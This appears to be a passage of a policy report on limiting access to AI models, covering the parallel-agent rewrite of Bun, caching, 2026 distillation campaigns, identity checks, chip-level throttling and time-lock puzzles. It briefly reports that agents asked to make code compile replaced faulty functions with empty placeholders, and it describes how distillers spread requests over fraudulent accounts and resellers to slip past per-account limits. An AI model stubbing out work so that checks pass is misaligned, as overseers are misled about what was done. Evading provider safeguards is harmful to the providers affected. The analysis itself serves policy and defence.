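With 10 hours of dependent steps, 640 hours of divisible work and 64 agents, the project takes 20 hours without a delay. A delay that triples the length of each step raises this to 60 hours. The customer could cut the time to 33 hours by using 640 agents, but no number of agents could bring it below 30. A concurrency limit of 64 agents would keep it at 60.

### The port of Bun

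In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used parallel agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which Claude agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to rewrite the 535,496 lines by hand, which is plausible for a program of this size, but nobody has tested it. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

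Sumner divided the program among the agents, with up to 64 working at once, rather than having them make repeated attempts at a single task, as in parallel sampling. At the peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the durations of the translation and the compiler repairs, and the others come from Sumner.

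| Stage | Time | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing translation rules with Claude | About 3 hours | Nothing |
| Translating 1,448 files | About 2 days | The rules and a trial with three files |
| Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors | About 12 hours | The translated files |
| Reducing the files with failing tests from 972 to 23 | 2 days | A program that compiled and ran |
| Passing all tests on Linux | Another day and a half | The earlier repairs |

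Writing the code took only about two of the 11 days. The agents could not test the program until it compiled and started, and each round of tests revealed faults they had to fix before the next round. The steps within each stage also had to happen in order. One agent wrote a change, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied the corrections.

The computer setup, rather than the model, caused some of the lost time. Agents working in the same folder disrupted one another's changes, so Sumner restricted the commands they could use. A slow search command could stop the computer from reading or writing files for minutes, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

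The project also depended on a good verifier. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for both versions. A weaker check, such as whether the code compiled, would have been misleading. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors without doing the work. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem disappeared within a few hours.

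The result was good enough for Anthropic to use in Claude Code, its programming tool. Sumner reported that Claude Code had included the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) found convincing evidence of this in his own copy, including a Bun version number newer than the latest official release.

A delay alone would have preserved most of the time saved. If every reply had taken three times as long, the port would have taken at most 33 days, since the delay would not have slowed the compiler, the tests or Sumner. To stretch the work to a year, the provider would have had to make each reply take at least 33 times as long. A concurrency limit would have done more. With four agents instead of 64, the translation could have taken up to 32 days instead of two, and the compiler repairs up to eight days instead of 12 hours, unless Sumner had spread the agents over several accounts.

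## What do caching, extra accounts and distillation do to a limit?

Customers can get more out of a limited model by opening more accounts. They can also stay within one account's limit and reuse work, because agents resend much of the same text with every request and a finished answer remains useful.

### How prompt caching works

A model processes its input before it writes anything. For each input token, it calculates intermediate results called key-value states, which it reuses to process or write later tokens. An agent that resends its whole history with each request would make the provider repeat most of these calculations.

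Prompt caching avoids processing the same text repeatedly. As OpenAI's documentation explains, the provider saves the model's states for the beginning of a prompt. When a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model loads those states and processes only the text that follows. If the customer changes a word near the start, the model has to process everything from that word onwards again. The model still writes a new answer to every request, so two identical requests can produce different answers.

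For OpenAI's recent models, the shared beginning must be at least 1,024 tokens long to be cached. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. Saving it for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use usually costs a tenth of the normal price. At these rates, using the same beginning in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once without caching, instead of ten times as much.

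Providers differ on whether cached tokens count towards a rate limit. OpenAI counts them all. Anthropic counts tokens when it saves them to the cache but not when it reads them back, an exemption it introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, also exempts cached tokens. But it subtracts them only after processing a request, so a customer who sends many long requests at once can still hit the limit, according to Groq's *Prompt caching*.

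If a share *h* of the input is cached and doesn't count towards the limit, a limit of *A* tokens allows *A*/(1 − *h*) tokens of input. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 80 per cent of input cached can send 10 million tokens a minute. With 90 per cent cached, the customer can send 20 million, ten times the published limit.

| Limit | Input admitted with 90% cached, compared with none |
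|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit on input tokens per minute | 10 times |
| OpenAI's limit on tokens per minute | The same |
| Spending cap, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price | 5.3 times |

Agents can realistically have 90 per cent of their input cached. OpenAI describes one agent that exceeded that share because of its long history, and a program for grading conversations that reached about 70 per cent. For the longest requests in the power electronics experiment, exempting cached input from the limit would multiply the allowance by more than 50.

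Exempting cached tokens makes sense for sharing computers fairly, since reading saved states takes much less computation than calculating them. But it makes the limit a poor guide to what an agent can do. With 90 per cent of input tokens cached, the input limit in Anthropic's lowest published tier would allow about 576 cyber attempts a day instead of 57, if each used 50 million tokens and wrote no more than a million tokens of output. The output limit and the monthly spending cap would then matter more than the input limit.

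### Stored answers and stored results

Response caching saves more computation than prompt caching because the model doesn't run at all. A program stores past questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when someone asks the same question again. The program can run on the customer's own computer, where the provider cannot count how often people use it.

The simplest cache reuses a stored answer only when a new question is identical to an earlier one. Others match questions by meaning, converting each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists. If the closest stored question is similar enough, the cache returns its answer. Loosening the standard for similarity produces more matches but more mistakes. For example, "Can I cancel my order?" and "Can I cancel my order after it has shipped?" are similar but may need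 different answers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company answers 60 per cent of its customers' questions from a cache and that 3 per cent of those matches are wrong. A quota of 1,000 requests then serves 2,500 questions, but 45 customers receive an answer to a question they didn't ask. That error rate may be acceptable for a help desk. Caching would be of little use to an agent working on an unfamiliar problem, because it rarely asks the same question twice.

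A cap on requests limits how quickly people can get new results from a model, but not how often they use the ones they have. The Rust version of Bun, for example, runs on its users' computers without sending Claude another request, and Astra's program for the moving keyboard kept clicking keys without waiting for the model. Proofs and plans are just as easy to reuse.

An attacker who uses a model to write a program that exploits a flaw in widely used software can run it against thousands of organizations. A quota limits how many such programs the attacker can make, but not the number of victims. Defenders can eventually make the stored program useless by repairing the flaw, but they have no similar remedy for a poison recipe.

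People can also buy other users' conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as hard to stop. The buyer needs no account with the provider, and the original customers may have stayed within their limits.

### Distillation as storage

Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A response cache can only answer questions close to those whose answers it has stored, while a student can apply what it has learned to new questions. Its owner can run it without sending the teacher another request, so the student keeps its abilities even if the teacher's provider later tightens a limit.

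AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The controversy is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Besides that model's outputs, they need a reasonably good model to start from and the hardware to train it.

The student can learn from the teacher's final answers, its reasoning or its judgements about which of several answers is best. Providers usually hide the full reasoning and show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the hidden reasoning helps a student. All training runs started from the same student model. Some runs used only what a user would normally see (answers, summaries of reasoning and interactions with tools), while others also included the teacher's exact reasoning.

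Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and that their advantage persisted at larger inference budgets after further training. Hiding the reasoning should therefore make copying less effective, although a student can still learn from visible answers. OpenAI also warned that a student trained on harmless programming and defensive security work might acquire skills useful for attacks. A provider that limited only dangerous requests would miss this kind of copying.

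### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer.

- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges. It sought reasoning, replacements for politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship, and grades that could guide the training of another model.
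- Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools or operate a computer.
- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly aimed at coding agents and the use of tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic responded with better detection, stricter checks on some kinds of account, and information sharing with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, but the campaigns still grew. In a later report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which allegedly used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models. It attributed 12.1 million exchanges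 in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report.

These counts may overstate how much training material the companies collected. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked over 15,000 users to related activity. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up process and strengthened its protection of hidden reasoning.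 By November, it was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

Google has also argued that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and more cheaply, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Google's Gemini models among the targets in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies and say the copying has gone on since at least late 2024.

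### What is disputed

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, which come from the companies that say they were copied. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence, partly from technical data about the requests. None of the three had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI attributed the core of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators were working together.

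Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not report how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", which is a stronger claim than the counts of exchanges can support. A large number of exchanges is good evidence that a company used Claude heavily, but it doesn't show how much of the resulting model's ability came from Claude. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that copying explains part of China's apparent progress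 under those restrictions.

Fortune (2026) raised the question of where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. For a provider setting a limit, the legal answer matters less than the practical effect. A competitor could pay for every answer, break no law, and still use those answers to train an ability into its own model, where the provider's limit doesn't apply.

### How much copying a single account would allow

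These campaigns ranged from 150,000 to 151 million exchanges, so no single figure describes what copying requires. A narrow skill presumably takes fewer examples than a broad set of abilities, and better examples reduce the number further.

If each exchange produces 4,000 output tokens at $10 per million and input costs nothing, an exchange costs 4 cents. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would then cost $6,000. An account capped at $500 a month would take a year to buy them, while one capped at $200,000 a month could buy them all in the first month. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $6 million and take the larger account two and a half years.

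A strict spending cap could therefore hold back a company with only one account. But a company that spent $500 a month on each of 3,500 accounts could buy the 151 million exchanges in three and a half months.

### Why more accounts defeat a limit on each one

If a limit allows each account *c* requests a day, someone with *m* accounts can send *m* × *c* a day. The campaigns used so many accounts that they averaged very few requests per account.

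| Companies accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | All activity reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Almost 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 a day |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Operators seen by OpenAI, some linked to Moonshot | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

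On Alibaba's busiest day, its accounts sent an average of 860 requests each, fewer than Anthropic's lowest published tier now allows in one minute. Some accounts probably sent far more than the average, and the limits may have been lower at the time. But even at the old limit of 50 requests a minute, an account could send 860 requests in about 17 minutes.

To hold that day's total to 100,000 exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than 30. A limit that low would make the service useless for many honest customers. The power electronics agent, for example, needed 153 requests for a single run.

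The accounts can be with different suppliers. Resellers buy access from the provider and pass on their own customers' requests, so the provider may see a single account when hundreds of people are using it. In February, Anthropic described a reselling network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's users allegedly received Claude's answers without knowing it, so people can use a provider's model without ever dealing with that provider.

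Cloud platforms add routes to the same model. A customer who subscribes to Claude through Amazon's cloud receives starting limits there, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. Anthropic manages those limits itself, so it could in principle add up a customer's use across Amazon's cloud and its own service. It cannot do this when a customer splits a task between Claude and a competitor's model, because neither company sees the other's records.

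Brockman has said that preventing distillation is ultimately a technical question, Semafor reports, whereas Anthropic argues that no company can solve the problem alone. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. This report supports Anthropic's argument, because a technical defence at one provider can work well while copying continues elsewhere.

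### Identity checks and a cap on the whole service

A provider could apply each limit to a person or company instead of an account. It would then have to know who its customers are, as banks do under laws against money laundering. Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development to carry out such know-your-customer checks. Ansari summarizes related work in which Heim and others argued that these companies could also keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules.

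Ansari points out that the proposal fits training better than everyday use. A customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and commits to a long job. Customers of a finished model send huge numbers of small requests, often from programs, and monitoring each request intrudes much more on their privacy.

To enforce a rate limit, the provider would need to know which accounts belong to the same customer so that it could add up their tokens, but it would not have to read the requests. If Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had shared one allowance, opening another account would not have given it more tokens. The provider would have to identify customers reliably, though, and Anthropic says that the networks use false identities and stolen payment methods. Resellers would also have to check their own customers and give the provider enough information to add up each customer's use.

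A cap on the whole service works even if the provider can't tell who its users are. If it answers at most *G* requests a day, nobody can get more than *G*, however many accounts they open. But the cap has to be high enough to serve all honest customers, so a large campaign can fit well within it. On a service that answers 100 million requests a day, Alibaba's busiest day would be only 3 per cent of the traffic.

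A shared cap on unverified accounts would be more practical. If the provider allowed all such accounts together a million requests a day, an operator with 3,500 accounts and one with 350,000 would have the same maximum. Alibaba's peak would have fallen by at least two thirds, unless some of its accounts had passed the identity check. However, honest newcomers would have to compete with the operator for the million requests.

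### Making each useful query more expensive

Some defences allow the requests but make copying harder. If a fraction *p* of attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeds, and the attempts are independent, an operator needs an average of 1/*p* attempts for each success. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The average number of attempts would rise from about 2 to 500. For reasoning produced in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, which would raise the average from about 4 attempts to 111.

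Those extra attempts cost an operator little if the provider doesn't charge for blocked requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. It has also set stricter limits for customers who keep trying. At that error rate, the firm with 1,200 files would pay for about one wrongly blocked request.

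Closing accounts quickly has a similar effect. Suppose an operator pays $20 for each new account. The average Alibaba account handled about 43,000 exchanges, so the fee would add about a twentieth of a cent to the price of each exchange. If the provider closed accounts after 400 exchanges, the fee would add 5 cents, which is more than the tokens cost in the earlier example. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours.

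In October, Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This figure comes from the company's own measurements and covers only hidden reasoning, not ordinary answers. Anthropic also said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. The defences also forced some developers to update their software, and the company says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

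In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed "calibrated proof of work" to protect the much simpler classification models of the time from copying. A customer's computer had to solve a puzzle before the customer could read an answer, and the puzzle became harder as the customer's queries revealed more about the model. The researchers reported that this could increase an attacker's computation up to a hundredfold while at most doubling an ordinary user's.

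A puzzle of this kind would probably do less against the companies accused in 2026. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had required 100 seconds of computation, the total would have taken one machine 174 days, or 174 machines one day. A company that trains large models has far more machines than that. If the provider measured each account separately, an operator with thousands of accounts might never reveal enough through any one of them to receive a hard puzzle.

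### Open-weight models

None of these checks applies to a model that people can run themselves, so a provider's cap restricts access to an ability only until an open-weight model has it too. If open-weight models are *m* months behind on a task, the cap delays access by at most *m* months.

By July 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models was already small on hacking. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved most of the challenges at the full budget, more than Claude Opus 4.8 and somewhat fewer than GPT-5.5. Even with a strict cap on both American models, a user could have solved most of the challenges with DeepSeek. The gap may be wider on longer and harder attacks, which the challenges do not represent well.

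Distillation can shorten the lag. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled cyber abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CAISI, an American government centre that evaluates AI models, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to get around. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much of the model's cyber ability came from distillation. No provider can impose a quota on the copies that people have downloaded.

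Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. Ansari also cites Gomes, who expects restrictions on these models to move the risk elsewhere unless governments also regulate hardware. Hardware still limits what most people can do with an open-weight model, because the largest models need expensive chips and anyone who wants to run hundreds of agents at once has to buy or rent enough of them.

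## Can a limit be built into hardware or cryptography?

A provider's rate limit is a setting in its own software, so it lasts only as long as the provider wants it to. According to Ansari, customers' quotas at Google and Amazon can be adjusted from a web page, without new equipment. Commercial pressure tends to push limits up, and OpenAI has halved the purchases a customer must make to qualify for its $200,000 allowance. A company that had promised to keep a dangerous model slow would face similar pressure if a rival offered a faster one.

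A firmer limit would hold even if the provider changed its mind. Engineers have proposed building limits into the chips that run the models, and cryptographers have devised computations that take a minimum time no matter how many computers work on them.

### Slowing a chip's memory

An AI chip spends much of its time moving numbers between its memory and its calculating units. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes four circuits that restrict this movement while the chip is running. Software could not access the circuits, so neither the model nor the operator's programs could switch them off.

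The circuits affect reading input and writing output differently. A model reads many tokens together and uses the same data repeatedly, so it needs a large store of data nearby. It writes one token at a time for each answer and often has to wait for data to arrive.

Three of the circuits act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. The fourth acts on the smaller memory inside each of the chip's cores. The table shows how much speed the chip loses when a circuit cuts the resource it limits to one-eighth of normal or, for the cache delay, makes the wait eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

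| Control | How it works | Speed lost in reading | Speed lost in writing | Time to settle | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 80,000 cycles | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Holds each request to the cache for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | No comparable figure | 10,680 |
| Cache response rate | Limits how often the cache returns data | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles | 10,400 |
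| Core memory access | Lets a core use fewer memory banks at once | 63% | 17% | 5,000 cycles | None |

An 80 per cent loss of speed makes the work take five times as long. If an answer normally takes 2 seconds of reading and 18 seconds of writing, the cache delay would stretch it to about 92 seconds. The smaller cache would stretch it only to 29 seconds, because it hardly slows writing.

The circuits are cheap and quick. Ten thousand flip-flops are a tiny addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Even the slowest control settles in about 57 microseconds at the chip's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

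Ma and Forzani also tried the circuits on six programs from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. These programs slowed down far less than the language models did, except for one that relies heavily on the cores' own memory. By contrast, switching off some of the cores slowed nearly everything.

These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and nobody has built the circuits into a real chip. Ma and Forzani simulated the main calculations of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They expect similar results on newer chips, which have the same kinds of memory, although the exact losses may differ.

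The simulation measured running time, not success at tasks, so it can't show which abilities a throttled model would lose. The earlier example of an intruder's agent gives a rough idea. The agent had 90 minutes to complete 200 steps of 20 seconds each. If computation fills each step, a 26 per cent loss of speed is enough to make the agent miss the deadline. But if the team needs two days to notice the intruder, even an 80 per cent loss isn't enough, because the agent still finishes in under six hours.

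### Making up the loss with more chips

Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled AI system must either produce work of the same quality more slowly or keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model. That is true of a single chip, but an operator can also use more chips. Five chips at a fifth of their normal speed can handle as many separate requests an hour as one chip at full speed, although each answer still takes five times as long.

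An operator can also remove some of the added latency by splitting the calculations for each answer among several chips. The chips then have to exchange data at every step, so five slow chips would usually take longer than one fast one. The simulation covered only a single chip, so it doesn't show how much latency splitting the work would remove.

A chip usually answers many requests at once, in a batch, and the simulated cache delay worked best when the batch was small. Once a batch reached roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per step, the other three controls became more effective. Whoever throttled the chip would have to choose a control that suited the work, or use several together.

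Throttling therefore forces a choice between slower answers and a weaker model only if it covers nearly all the chips the operator can get. An operator with 1,000 chips running at a fifth of their speed has the throughput of 200 unthrottled chips. To make up the difference, it would need another 4,000 throttled chips, which is a large and conspicuous purchase, but only 800 chips without throttling circuits. No AI chip in use today has these circuits.

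A hardware limit also needs a way to decide when to throttle. Ma and Forzani suggest that the chip could detect dangerous behaviour, or that a trusted authority could send it a signed command. Detection by the chip would require advances in understanding what happens inside a model. If the provider held the key for signing commands, the hardware limit would be no firmer than a software one.

### Chips that need a licence

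Other designs count a chip's work and stop it when its allowance runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some essential function such as addition or the routing of data. Each block stores an allowance and works as follows:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip is switched on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
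3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature.
4. A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation subtracts one, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

The random number prevents the operator from using the same licence twice. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Stealing the authority's signing key would be easier, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

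Such a counter implements a quota in hardware. If the authority issues licences on a fixed schedule, the quota becomes a rate limit averaged over the licence period. A shorter period gives tighter control, but Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences for existing chips, enforced by the chip's built-in software. A licence could arrive on a physical drive, so the operator would not need an internet connection to renew it. An authority could make renewal conditional on a report of the chip's activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a chip that shuts down or slows severely once it has used up its budget. RAND, a research organization, has proposed a fallback to 1 per cent of normal performance,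 at which an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take 33 minutes.

A licensed chip's customers all share one allowance, so extra accounts don't increase the total. But as with a cap on the whole service, an allowance large enough for honest customers is also large enough for some misuse. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cyber attempt at AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens would take one chip about seven hours if it processed every token afresh. A data centre with 10,000 chips could make more than 30,000 such attempts a day, and the provider's software would still control who could make them.

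### How ready the chips are

None of these designs was close to widespread use in 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a companion survey to *Beyond Training*, rated on-chip counters and built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they were plausible but had no working prototypes. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and software can access them. These counters might be good enough where the operator cooperates.

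Licences could be available sooner if they used the security features already in Nvidia's chips, though these were not designed to resist a government with physical access to the chip. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate features already built into a processor, is a commercial precedent.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari considers remote slowdown even less likely politically than technically, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable.

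American legislation is moving towards tracking chips rather than slowing them. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act, which still had to pass, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring stocks. Nvidia has said it wants no kill switches in its chips, and the bill doesn't require them. It includes a clause, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, that says it does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's function.

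### Computations that take a minimum time

Cryptography offers a way to impose a delay without special chips. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described time-lock puzzles in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody could read until later. The sender multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get *n*, chooses a starting number *a*, and asks the recipient to calculate

*a*^(2^*T*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The recipient squares *a*, takes the remainder, squares the result, and continues until there have been *T* squarings. The final number is the key to the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors finish hardly any sooner than one.

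Because the sender knows the primes *p* and *q*, they can take a shortcut by first replacing the huge exponent 2^*T* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *a* = 2 and *T* = 6, the recipient works through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2^6 = 64 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for the recipient to find this shortcut.

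A time-lock puzzle fixes the number of steps, but the time depends on how fast the recipient's computer can do them. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary computer, and a team with specialized hardware needed about two months.

Verifiable delay functions, which Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues defined in 2018, add a proof that anyone can check quickly. Each input has only one valid output, and calculating it takes a set number of steps in sequence. In a method by Benjamin Wesolowski, the solver first calculates *y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *n*. The checker then picks a random prime *ℓ*. Dividing 2^*T* by *ℓ* gives a quotient *Q* and a remainder *r*, and the solver sends *π* = *x*^*Q* mod *n*. The checker accepts *y* if

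*π*^*ℓ* × *x*^*r* = *y* (mod *n*)

The equation holds for a correct answer because *Qℓ* + *r* = 2^*T*. The checker does only a few hundred multiplications instead of millions or billions. Nobody can be allowed to know the prime factors of *n*, because anyone who did could produce *y* and its proof immediately, so a provider that generated *n* itself could fake its own delays.

### Adding a puzzle to each request

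A provider could require customers to solve a puzzle for every request. The customer would send the request, and the server would reply with a fresh random number. Both would combine this number with the text of the request to get the same starting value *x*. The customer would then calculate *y* and its proof, and the server would check them before running the model.

If a customer's computer can do a million squarings a second, *T* = 40 million gives a delay of 40 seconds. A customer with hardware ten times as fast would wait only 4 seconds. The provider could raise *T* to 400 million to make that customer wait 40 seconds, but everyone with an ordinary computer would then wait nearly seven minutes.

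The puzzles slow dependent requests just as a deliberate delay does. The firm tracing an error through 50 files would have to solve 50 puzzles one after another, which adds 33 minutes. It can't start a puzzle early unless it can guess the exact text of the request, and an agent's next request usually contains the model's last answer.

Although a single puzzle can't be split among processors, the puzzles for separate requests can be solved in parallel. The firm checking 1,200 files could solve all 1,200 puzzles at once on 1,200 processor cores and lose only 40 seconds. At an illustrative 5 cents per core-hour, this would cost 67 cents. Alibaba's alleged peak of 3 million exchanges in a day would have needed about 1,400 cores, which is a small number for a company that owns data centres. As a way to make queries expensive, these puzzles are therefore as weak as the proof of work that Dziedzic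 and colleagues proposed.

A provider that only wants to slow its answers can use a timer, which doesn't waste electricity as a puzzle does. A puzzle is useful only if somebody else wants evidence of the delay, and even then it doesn't prove that the customer waited. The provider could answer a favoured customer immediately, solve the puzzle afterwards, and still have a valid proof for its records.

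To close this gap, the chip itself would have to check the proof before starting work. Such a chip could also enforce a rate if each puzzle started from the previous answer, because nobody could extend the chain of answers faster than the fastest solver. If the chip received a fixed allowance for each new answer, it would need neither a trusted clock nor regular signatures from an authority. But this design depends on the same kind of tamper-resistant counter as Petrie's, which doesn't yet exist as a working chip.

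### Which limits each approach could enforce

| Approach | Rate | Total use | Concurrency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory throttling | Yes, for each chip | No | No | Partly, since an operator can divide an answer among more chips |
| Licences with a counter | Yes, averaged over the licence period | Yes, for each chip | No | Only after the allowance runs out |
| A puzzle for each request | No | No | No | Yes, if the provider insists on it |
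| A chain of puzzles checked by the chip | Yes, for each chip | No | No | No |

Per-chip limits would cap a whole service only if someone also kept count of its chips. None of the approaches limits concurrency, and none can set a different limit for each customer, so the provider's software would still have to do both.

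## Can an outsider check that a limit is in force?

No AI chip in use today enforces a limit on its own, so the provider's software has to do it. To check a limit, an outsider must find out what that software does on machines the provider controls.

Suppose a provider announces that it caps a model at 5 million tokens a day for each customer. An auditor would have to establish four things:

- The limit exists, so the software refuses requests beyond 5 million tokens.
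- It applies to everyone, including favoured customers, the provider's own staff and the agents they run.
- It stayed in force for the whole period, including when the auditor wasn't looking.
- It restricts what people can achieve with the model as well as the number of tokens they use.

No single test covers all four. The last also depends on measuring ability at different token budgets. A limit of five million tokens a day would keep a billion-token project from finishing for months, but would still allow two cyber attempts a day at AISI's smaller budget.

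### Sending too many requests

LatticeFlow AI's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes the simplest check, a burst test. The tool sends more simultaneous requests than the declared limit allows and checks for code 429 or a similar error. The service scores 1.0 if it refuses at least one request and 0.0 if it answers them all. A provider that declares a limit of 60 requests a minute could therefore answer 999 of 1,000 simultaneous requests and still score 1.0. The one refusal might even come from an overloaded server, since some providers also use code 429 for overload.

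A stricter test is to count the requests that pass. If the provider uses a token bucket that holds 60 credits and gains 60 a minute, at most 660 requests can pass in ten minutes. If 700 pass, the declared limit is not in force on that account.

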